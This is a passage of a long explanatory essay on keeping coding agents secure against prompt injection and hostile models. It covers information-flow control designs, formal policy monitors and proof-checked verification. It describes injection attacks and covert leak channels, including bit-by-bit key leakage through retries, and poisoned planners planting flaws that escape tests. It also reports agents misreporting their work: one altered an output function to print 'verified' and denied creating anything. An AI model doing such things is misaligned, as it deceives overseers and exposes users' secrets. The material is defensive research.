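In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The plan has three steps: fetch the email, use the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address. Suppose an outsider wrote the email and included text that makes the quarantined model return the outsider's address instead. The text can't add a step, because the planner has already written the plan and never receives the email, but it can change the address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, and the policy allows messages only to trusted recipients. If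 the address isn't trusted, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

Willison proposed the pair of models in 2023, and CaMeL's main addition is the check on the address. On its own, the pair protects only the choice of steps, so it would have sent the reminder to the outsider.

### FIDES and the option to look

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the usual agent loop. The planner chooses each step after the previous one instead of writing a complete program at the start.

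When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the contents, but the whole conversation then takes on the stricter label, and the policy may refuse later actions.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to yes-or-no answers, for example on whether an email asks for a meeting. Hostile text can influence the answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on the answer.

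Costa and colleagues use two basic rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if no untrusted data influenced it. The permitted-flow rule allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

### Security and completed tasks

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads. AgentDojo has no group of coding tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about the developer's agent.

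Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The percentages below are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the attack counts exclude cases the benchmark misjudged.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
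| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack that broke the policy, and hiding data in variables recovered part of the lost work in three of the four groups. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because nothing prevented the planner from opening a hostile variable and continuing. A better planner also helped, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 model.

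*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) later reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, their own small programming language for agents. Randori's planner can endorse untrusted data, which means relabelling it as trusted. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without attacks and many more times with them.

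| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The policy checks nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are at least about 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

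Few attacks succeeded even with CaMeL's checks off. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never call, so planning before reading was usually enough to stop it. Two of CaMeL's five failures came from a task in which the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran. Fixing a stranger's repository is more like that task than like summarising a list of payments, so a coding agent would probably depend more on the policy checks.

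Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that completion rates make information-flow control look too expensive. Real products stop an ordinary agent before consequential actions and ask a person, but benchmarks count its tasks as complete however many approvals they would have needed. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini could finish with no approval at all:

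| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, which asks only when a call fails the policy check | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels let an agent do more on its own. When the agent has to ask for approval, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person approves legitimate actions and stops those caused by an attack. The studies of approval prompts give little reason to expect that, so the figures for work done without approval are more useful.

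Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each task, but a careless endorsement can then authorise all ten actions.

### What the LLMbda proof guarantees

A benchmark covers only the attacks that someone included in it. Garby and colleagues instead proved a property called noninterference for every program in LLMbda, including programs that a model writes and runs during the job. Under this property, attacker-controlled parts of the input can influence only the parts of the result labeled "untrusted". If a value passes a check that it is trusted, and no program endorsed it, the attacker's text did not influence it.

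If a program runs twice with inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts, everything in the results without the "untrusted" label should be the same both times. Because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, the theorem compares the probabilities of the possible results rather than two individual runs.

The theorem has one exception: untrusted data may affect whether the program finishes. Garby and colleagues bound the effect. If the two versions fail to finish with probabilities *d*₁ and *d*₂, the visible results differ by at most

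(*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

where the difference is half the sum of the gaps in probability over all visible results. If the versions fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, the bound is 0.03. If both always finish, the visible probabilities are identical.

The machine-checked proofs cover both the language's definition and the interpreter that calls the model. FIDES has a narrower theorem about one fixed agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

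The guarantee holds only if the developer labels each source of data correctly and makes each tool that can do harm check those labels before it acts. If someone labels the stranger's repository as trusted, the guarantee no longer protects against the stranger.

Endorsement is a deliberate exception to the guarantee. Both successful attacks on Randori used the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the planner endorsed them. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but can't do the task for an honest user either. The second theorem matters more than the first for the developer's credential clause. In it, Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing untrusted data can't turn a secret into public data, because the language tracks integrity and secrecy separately.

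### Why labels pile up

When a program adds two numbers, anyone can see that the sum depends on both. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its answer, so the answer has to carry the labels of everything the model read. In the usual notation, data *z* made from *x* and *y* gets the combined label

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. Similarly, a result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. The labels that record these restrictions can therefore only get stricter as work continues, unless someone grants an exception.

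In the login example, the agent reads the settings file, which is secret, and the stranger's code, which is untrusted. Everything the model writes after that counts as both secret and untrusted, so a strict policy blocks even a question for the documentation site that has nothing to do with the keys.

Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured it in simulations that varied how many agents a system had, how they were connected and which tools each could use. These choices strongly affected how much useful work the labels blocked, but better arrangements couldn't prevent the loss entirely, so systems also need exceptions that relax labels.

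Deciding when an exception is safe is difficult. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that cautious labelling can make agents unusable without safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest research into more precise labels, either by removing an input to see whether the model's actions change or by tracing each input's influence inside the model. Both methods would replace a certain but overcautious label with an estimate that an attacker might be able to skew.

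Tracking that is too loose, by contrast, misses data it should follow. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that models paraphrase, combine and rewrite their inputs, which can lose the labels. For instance, a search for the exact text of a key would miss a key that the model had spelled out in words.

*Flowsh* (2026) applies labels to the shell, the tool that coding agents use most. It gives each command a label that combines the agent's label with those of everything the command reads. It puts that label on the command's output and on every file the command creates or changes. The labels stay on the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

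If the login test reads the keys, its output becomes secret, and so does any temporary file it writes. If the agent then reads that output, its repair to the source code becomes secret too. The developer couldn't publish the repair until someone decided that it contained no key. A person can make that decision about a short patch, but the credential clause then depends on one more approval.

### A coding agent has to read before it can plan

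Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contained. Sending Bob a reminder is data-independent, but fixing a failing test is not, because the agent can't choose a file to edit before it knows what failed. They classify only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

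According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. The planner could still write a plan that runs the test, sends the output and the code to the quarantined model, and saves whatever edit it returns. The quarantined model would then do nearly all the reasoning, but it couldn't open another file or try a second idea unless the plan provided for it.

FIDES can open the test output and replan, but the conversation then becomes untrusted. Many of its failures on the banking tasks happened because the agent had to read a file, after which the policy blocked the payment.

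An edit inside the project can't break either of the developer's first two clauses, and neither can a test run inside a sandbox that hides the keys and blocks the network. The policy can therefore allow both even when the conversation is untrusted. Only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, such as a web request or a push to a shared repository, need a label check. The agent can then explore and replan freely inside the sandbox.

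That arrangement gives up the protection that CaMeL gets from planning first. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who say their designs constrain agents in order to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Developers use coding agents because they can take on tasks that nobody has laid out in advance.

Dividing work among agents can also undo the separation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system in which each agent used CaMeL, but one agent's output became another agent's request. The second agent's planner treated that request as the user's, so an instruction hidden in the first agent's data could change the second agent's plan. A coding agent that passes jobs to helpers needs labels on the messages between them.

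### Leaks that the labels miss

Data can leak without anyone copying it. If an agent contacts one website when a secret is long and another when it is short, someone who watches the connections can tell which it is, even though neither request contains the secret. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak, and Costa and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing and the size of network messages. They considered a stronger guarantee but concluded that it would essentially ban any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret. Tallam and Miller list similar ways that CaMeL can leak data, including how often a loop repeats, whether an error occurs and how long a step takes.

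Garby and colleagues found two further leaks in CaMeL. In one, a plan changes a variable only under a secret condition. CaMeL makes the variable's label stricter only if the change happens. When the plan skips the change, the variable still looks public, but its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false.

The other leak comes from the loop that restarts a plan after a failure. This loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels, so each attempt starts with a clean record. Whether the policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret, so a restart can reveal one bit of it. One bit is usually harmless, but a key of 40 characters with 64 possible symbols in each position has only 240 bits, so repeated restarts could reveal all of it.

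LLMbda avoids the second leak by keeping the retry loop inside the tracked program. Randori tests its plan on made-up data until the plan works, and only then runs it on the real data, so no failure on real data affects a later attempt. LLMbda's theorem covers a program's results but not its running time, so information could still leak through timing.

These leaks matter less if the agent never handles the key. A placeholder has nothing to reveal, however many bits escape.

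### When a model writes the policy

With information-flow control, someone must decide which data is secret, which sources to trust and where each kind of data may go. CaMeL's designers list this work among its main limitations, since users must write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that relies on users to think through such rules.

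*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that enforces written rules without trusting the model. It records every message, tool call and result, along with which earlier events could have influenced each one. The paper's main example is a rule that blocks an outgoing message if untrusted input influenced it and it carries sensitive data. Under this rule, an agent that has read a stranger's code but no secrets can still search the web. On AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control and completed substantially more tasks.

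FORGE's trusted computing base includes the monitor and the code that records events, but not the agent's model. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants. FORGE can translate a policy from ordinary language into formal rules, but each translated clause then depends on whatever translated it, as with the translation tools described earlier.

A model that writes the policy from the developer's request alone, before the agent reads the repository, can make mistakes, but a stranger's file can't influence it. If the model revises the policy during the job, hostile text may reach it.

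*CaMeLoT* adds a partial safeguard. A model helps turn the user's request into formal requirements, and ordinary code then rejects any that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. This check doesn't catch a requirement that looks sensible but leaves something out.

A model can also re-enter the trusted computing base when the policy relies on one to handle exceptions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), ordinary code tracks which private records an agent has read and blocks their release to untrusted recipients. If the recipient is unknown, a prompted model examines the message and decides whether it can be sent, so confidentiality then depends on that model's judgment.

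The developer's two clauses are easier to handle than most policies because they don't change between tasks. A person can write them once, although defining "credential" still takes care. A model might then suggest narrower rules for a particular job, such as which websites the agent needs. In FORGE, deny rules override allow rules, so a model that could only add denials might block useful work, but it couldn't create a new way for the keys to leak.

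### The company that runs the model

Even if the model is left out of the trusted computing base, the company that runs it still has to be trusted. When the harness sends a settings file containing keys to a hosted model, the provider receives the keys before the model produces any output, so checking the output can't prevent the disclosure. Costa and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that attackers can't observe what is sent to the model or what it returns, which in practice means trusting the provider and the connection to it.

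The provider is therefore in the trusted computing base for every secret that the harness sends it.

CaMeL can reduce what one provider sees. Its planner receives only the user's request, so, as Willison notes, a hosted model could do the planning while a smaller model on the user's own machine reads the private data. This works better for the reminder to Bob than for coding, where the more capable model usually needs to read the code. But that model doesn't need to read the keys, so a harness can replace them with placeholders and send it the rest.

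FIDES could in principle hide secrets from the planner the same way it hides hostile text. In the published tests, however, it hid only untrusted data in variables. Under that setting, a secret from a trusted source, such as the developer's own notes, would go straight into the planner's input.

### If someone has poisoned the weights

A model with poisoned weights could behave normally until a chosen situation triggers the hidden behaviour, even if the repository contains no hostile text. The argument about the virtual machine with no keys still holds, because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise do not assume that the weights are free of hidden behaviour.

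The designs that plan from the user's request are more exposed. Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all trust the planner. Under their own policy for sending data, a message can be sent if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if the agent decided to send it before reading anything untrusted. The second condition lets users share private data on purpose. A poisoned planner could use it to send a secret to anyone, because the system treats a decision made in a trusted conversation as the user's own.

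FORGE's example rule has the same gap, since it blocks a secret only if untrusted input influenced the message. The developer could close it by blocking every outgoing message that carries a secret. The credential clause would then no longer depend on why the model tried to send the key, but the agent couldn't send a key even when the developer wanted it to.

Garby and colleagues reach a similar result for LLMbda. If a plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised model can't violate the policy, because every sensitive tool checks labels itself. If the planner may endorse data, a compromised planner can label untrusted data as trusted and get past any check that relies on that label, but it can't remove a secrecy label this way.

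A poisoned planner would also be able to exploit the remaining leaks more easily than an outsider who injects text, because it could write a useful loop or delay into the plan, while the outsider depends on the plan already containing one. The AgentDojo tests used ordinary models and hostile data, so their success rates don't measure this risk.

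## Can the model be left out when the policy is about the code it writes?

Even a perfect sandbox can't enforce the developer's third clause, on planted flaws, because the repaired file leaves the sandbox when a colleague merges it.

An adversary who fully controls the model can write a repair that makes the test pass but also contains a flaw. The model is therefore in the trusted computing base for this clause unless something examines the code itself and reliably rejects planted flaws.

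### Thompson's compiler

The same problem arises with any program that produces other programs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described it for a compiler, which translates the source code that people write into instructions for a processor. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the Unix login program and mistranslates it. The resulting login program accepts the user's password and also one that the attacker knows.
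2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice that change. So the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it translates it.
3. The attacker translates the altered source once, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes both changes from the source. From then on, clean source code produces a compromised compiler, which produces a compromised login program.

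Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. An assembler, a loader or processor microcode could carry the same attack, which gets harder to detect at each lower level.

A coding agent also produces programs, but it writes source code, so a flaw in its repair is at least visible to anyone who reads the code. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more. That doesn't help much here, because the agent's code may reflect the wishes of a stranger who left a comment in the repository.

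### Checking a proof instead of trusting its author

Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished grid takes a minute, and the check works no matter who filled it in. For some software, an untrusted producer can likewise do the hard work and supply evidence, which a small trusted program then checks.

The idea goes back about half a century to LCF, a system for writing mathematical proofs on a computer. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Robin Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which a small kernel could be protected from the rest of such a system. Only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem", and it does so only by applying the rules of logic. Even if the rest of the program is large and full of mistakes, it can't produce a false theorem. Similarly, only one module can create L3M's permission tokens.

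Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the idea to programs from untrusted sources. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, an operating system publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. Unlike a signature, the proof is about what the program does, and the operating system checks it before running the program.

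If this worked for the developer's repair, the model could be left out of the trusted computing base for the third clause. The proof would exclude any flaw the policy ruled out, whether accidental or planted, though it wouldn't show who had written a flaw or why.

### Verified software that no person read

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) reports the most thorough attempt so far to apply this to code written by agents. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents build a set of proof checkers. The agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed only the specifications, which define precisely what each program must do.

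Philipp wanted to remove a weakness in existing tools. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into logical queries for a solver called z3. Roughly, each query asks whether anything could make the program break its specification. If z3 finds such a case, it can output the case for anyone to check. If z3 answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such case exists, there is nothing to check, and Verus accepts the answer. Researchers have found dozens of bugs that can make z3 answer wrongly, and an agent rewarded for passing the verifier has an incentive to find more.

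So Philipp accepts an "unsatisfiable" answer only if it comes with a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a verified checker can follow. Philipp gives a small example, with two unknowns, *x* and *y*, and four conditions:

1. *x* is true or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

A solver answers that no values of *x* and *y* meet all four. Its certificate adds two steps, each with a list of the earlier lines it uses:

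| Step | Claim | Lines used | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *x* is true | 1, 2 | It supposes that *x* is false. Line 1 then makes *y* true, which breaks line 2. |
| 6 | The conditions contradict each other | 5, 3, 4 | Line 5 makes *x* true. Line 3 then makes *y* true, which breaks line 4. |

Anyone could try all four combinations of *x* and *y* by hand, but 300 unknowns have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, too many to try. The solver has to search for a proof that avoids trying them all. The checker only has to verify each step of that proof, because every step lists the lines it needs. Since the checker never searches, it can be small enough to prove correct. The largest certificate in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes.

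For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers. They wrote a specification in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that descends from LCF, and proved that a checker meeting it never accepts a false claim. They then had Isabelle generate such a checker. Other agents then wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus. After review, Philipp's tools froze each specification so that the agents implementing it couldn't weaken it. A separate agent rebuilt everything and repeated the tests, because an agent's report on its own work wasn't accepted as evidence.

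This was circular, because Verus relies on z3, the solver Philipp had set out to distrust. The agents therefore extended z3 to write certificates and checked every answer that Verus had relied on, both for the three Rust checkers and for 17 small example programs. All 3,726 queries passed. Two checkers each accepted 3,710 of them, and a third accepted the other 16, which needed a different kind of reasoning. The third checker and one of the first two come from Isabelle and don't depend on Verus, so the Rust checkers weren't the only check on their own proofs. The checking took about as long as the original Verus verification.

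The 100% result applies to code for which the agents had designed the certificate format. Philipp doesn't offer it as an estimate for other people's programs.

### What Philipp still had to trust

Philipp publishes a list of everything the result depends on. The parts written for the project come to about 14,900 lines:

| Trusted part | Lines | Main check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 | A person reviewed them |
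| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 | A person reviewed them |
| Input readers and surrounding code for the Isabelle checkers | 5,649 | Tests, mostly against a second implementation |
| Input reader for one Rust checker | 1,659 | Tests against a second implementation |
| Code that prints the Rust checkers' verdicts | 1,150 | Stored hashes that reveal changes |
| Tools that protect specifications and look for cheating | 1,357 | Deliberate attacks |

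A person therefore had to read about 5,100 lines, while the agents had written about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The full list is much longer than the table because it also includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, and Verus's translator from Rust to its internal language. The translator has three known bugs that can make Verus accept a false claim, although the checkers use none of the features involved. Philipp also assumes that the hardware, the operating system and the build machine are sound.

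Philipp then tested the arrangement by planting defects. The verified checker rejected all five false certificates, but the ordinary tools around the checkers failed in six ways:

- The protection for frozen specifications covered the agents' editing tools but not the shell.
- The tool that looks for skipped proofs ignored some types of file.
- It also missed a skipped proof when the marker for it was split across two lines.
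- Nothing rejected meaningless tests, such as a test that compares a file with itself. All seven of these passed.
- No rule required the check on Verus's translation. It ran only because someone had told the agents to run it.
- An altered output function could print "verified" for a proof that the checker had rejected.

Li and colleagues found the first gap in commercial agents as well. An agent discovered the last one during an early version of the exercise, when it changed the output function and reported at the end that it had created nothing.

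After repairs, the tools stopped every planted defect, but Philipp had written the repairs knowing what those defects were. The tools also run under the agents' own account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Philipp recommends enforcing the protection from outside with a sandbox and signatures. So a sandbox can help with the third clause after all, by keeping the model away from the specification and the checker.

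Even perfect protection would not fix gaps in the specification. One specification requires that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the claim is true. A checker would still meet that specification if a hidden trigger made it reject good certificates, or if it secretly copied its input elsewhere. Philipp didn't build either backdoor, but the proofs don't rule them out, and only a person reading the specification could notice what it leaves out.

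### Seventeen million lines and one statement

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17,374,215 lines of Lean, the proof language used for L3M. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument and released only the Lean files.

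Nobody had to read 17 million lines to establish that the proof was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it within about a day:

1. Experts had already reviewed the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same exported proof.
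3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's files prove is the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The checkers read an exported file that couldn't run any code, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. One checker went through 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in three and a quarter minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

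People are still working out why the proof works. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that reduces the argument to thirteen numbered statements and doesn't yet prove any of them outright. The trusted computing base for the claim that the theorem is true included neither the model's honesty nor Alpöge's understanding.

The case is unusually favourable because the statement is short. It takes one line of Lean, on top of definitions that experts had checked, and means that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before the proof, and nobody could substitute an easier version unnoticed. A developer who wanted a proof about a repair would usually have to write a new statement first.

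### The specification

A correct proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but this version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, so no proof of it could pass Lean's check.

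A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) made one deliberately in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a subtraction that can't go below zero, so 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up, including 20. All six checks in a standard Lean tool correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

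A reader can misjudge what checked code proves even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its AI-generated mathematics results, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code might assume so.

A specification can also be too long to review with confidence. Buzzard writes on Xena that the statement of a theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked one important set of those definitions.

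### The checker

Even a small proof checker can be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the unsolved Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. An independent checker called nanoda, in a version one week out of date, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. De Moura says that developers proposed a fix to Lean an hour after receiving a short demonstration of the bug.

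Paulson drew a sceptical lesson about second checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura's account gives some evidence that they help. An OpenAI researcher using an AI system built for cybersecurity soon found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. The false Collatz proof also needed two different bugs to get past both programs. A second checker therefore makes an attack harder, provided people keep it up to date.

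*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker called con-leche. Claude wrote it under close supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, given standard set theory. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The proof rules out ordinary programming mistakes in the checker, but the compiler that translates it must still be trusted, so Lean's developers also made a version in Rust. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

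The code that displays a result needs to be correct too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's text handling that made a bogus proof look as though Lean had checked it. Philipp's altered output function caused the same kind of failure.

### The compiler and everything beneath it

Proofs about source code bring back Thompson's problem, because the processor runs what the compiler produced. For example, ten agents made lean-zip by rewriting zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and they proved facts about the new code. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes the result as proved "for every possible input". One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original.

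*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a test in which an agent attacked lean-zip with about 106 million automatically generated inputs. The test found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and that the proofs assume is correct, but none in the code that the agents had written in Lean. It also found that a malformed archive could crash the program, because nobody had proved anything about the part that reads archives.

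Both bugs were outside the area the proofs covered, which is encouraging for the proofs. For the developer's third clause, however, the areas the proofs didn't cover matter because an attacker would look there. The round-trip theorem is also weak by itself, since even a program that stored and returned its input unchanged would satisfy it.

Some researchers avoid trusting the compiler by proving facts about its output. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about the behaviour of a complete compiled program on Linux. If a compromised compiler of the kind Thompson described inserted behaviour that the specification ruled out, such a proof would fail. The processor still has to behave as the proof assumes.

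### When there is no specification

Most software has no full specification, and the repository in the example almost certainly doesn't. It has tests, each of which checks how the program behaves in one case. The failing test is a small piece of specification, and making it pass shows that the program now handles that case. But the stranger wrote the tests, and even tests written in good faith cover few cases. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex CLI reported tasks complete while most of the hidden tests failed.

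A planted flaw can be built to escape detection by tests. Suppose it acts only when a 64-bit number in the input has one particular value. A billion tests with random values would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of including that value. A proof about all inputs would rule the flaw out, but only if somebody had specified what the program should do.

Philipp measured how well the agents' tests caught subtle faults in the code that reads input for one of the checkers. There was no second implementation to compare this code with. Philipp's project made 18 small deliberate changes to the code, and 15 of them got past the agents' tests. Three of those 15 could have led to a false result, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Another 101 tests caught all 18. The agents' first tests were therefore poor evidence that the code was correct, but better tests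 were possible once a reviewer had thought about what could go wrong.

Verification also missed some changes. When Philipp's project made random changes to verified code, verification rejected 396 of the 492 altered programs that still compiled. Many of the remaining 96 had harmless changes, such as ones that didn't affect what the program did. In others, the specification didn't cover the behaviour that had changed.

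Automated bug-finding tools have a related limit. They work well when a fault causes a visible failure such as a crash. A logic bug breaks one of the implicit rules about how a program should behave, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause failures these tools detect. For example, a payment program that sends money to the wrong account may run without any visible failure, and a reviewer has to know which account was right to notice the fault.

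Careful people can miss subtle flaws for years. The database program SQLite has a reputation for having very few bugs, but *Breaking the WAL* (Sverre, 2026) recounts how its developers learned in 2026 of a flaw that had been there since 2010. The flaw depended on two operations happening at almost exactly the same time. The developers could not reproduce it in ordinary use and had to add special code to trigger it before they could confirm their fix.

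Models can help with review. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that their company's AI auditor found a critical flaw in a released cryptographic library. The flaw let an attacker forge a result that the library was supposed to verify. People then confirmed the flaw and worked out which projects it affected. But finding one flaw doesn't show that no others remain. Philipp also warns that the project's own reviews weren't fully independent, because the agents ran in separate sessions but used models from the same family.

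The SQLite and OpenVM flaws appear to have been honest mistakes. They show that bad code can get through testing and release, but not how often a reviewer would catch a planted flaw. Planted flaws can be harder to catch than accidental ones, because an attacker can choose a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake and put it where reviewers rarely look.

The developer's best protection may be that fixing one test usually takes a small change. A colleague can read every line of a ten-line repair and reject anything the fix doesn't need, which is much easier than searching a whole program for a hidden flaw. But unless the repaired function has a full specification and a proof, the clause holds against a hostile model only if the colleague catches every flaw the model planted. If there is any kind of flaw the colleague could miss, the model remains in the trusted computing base.
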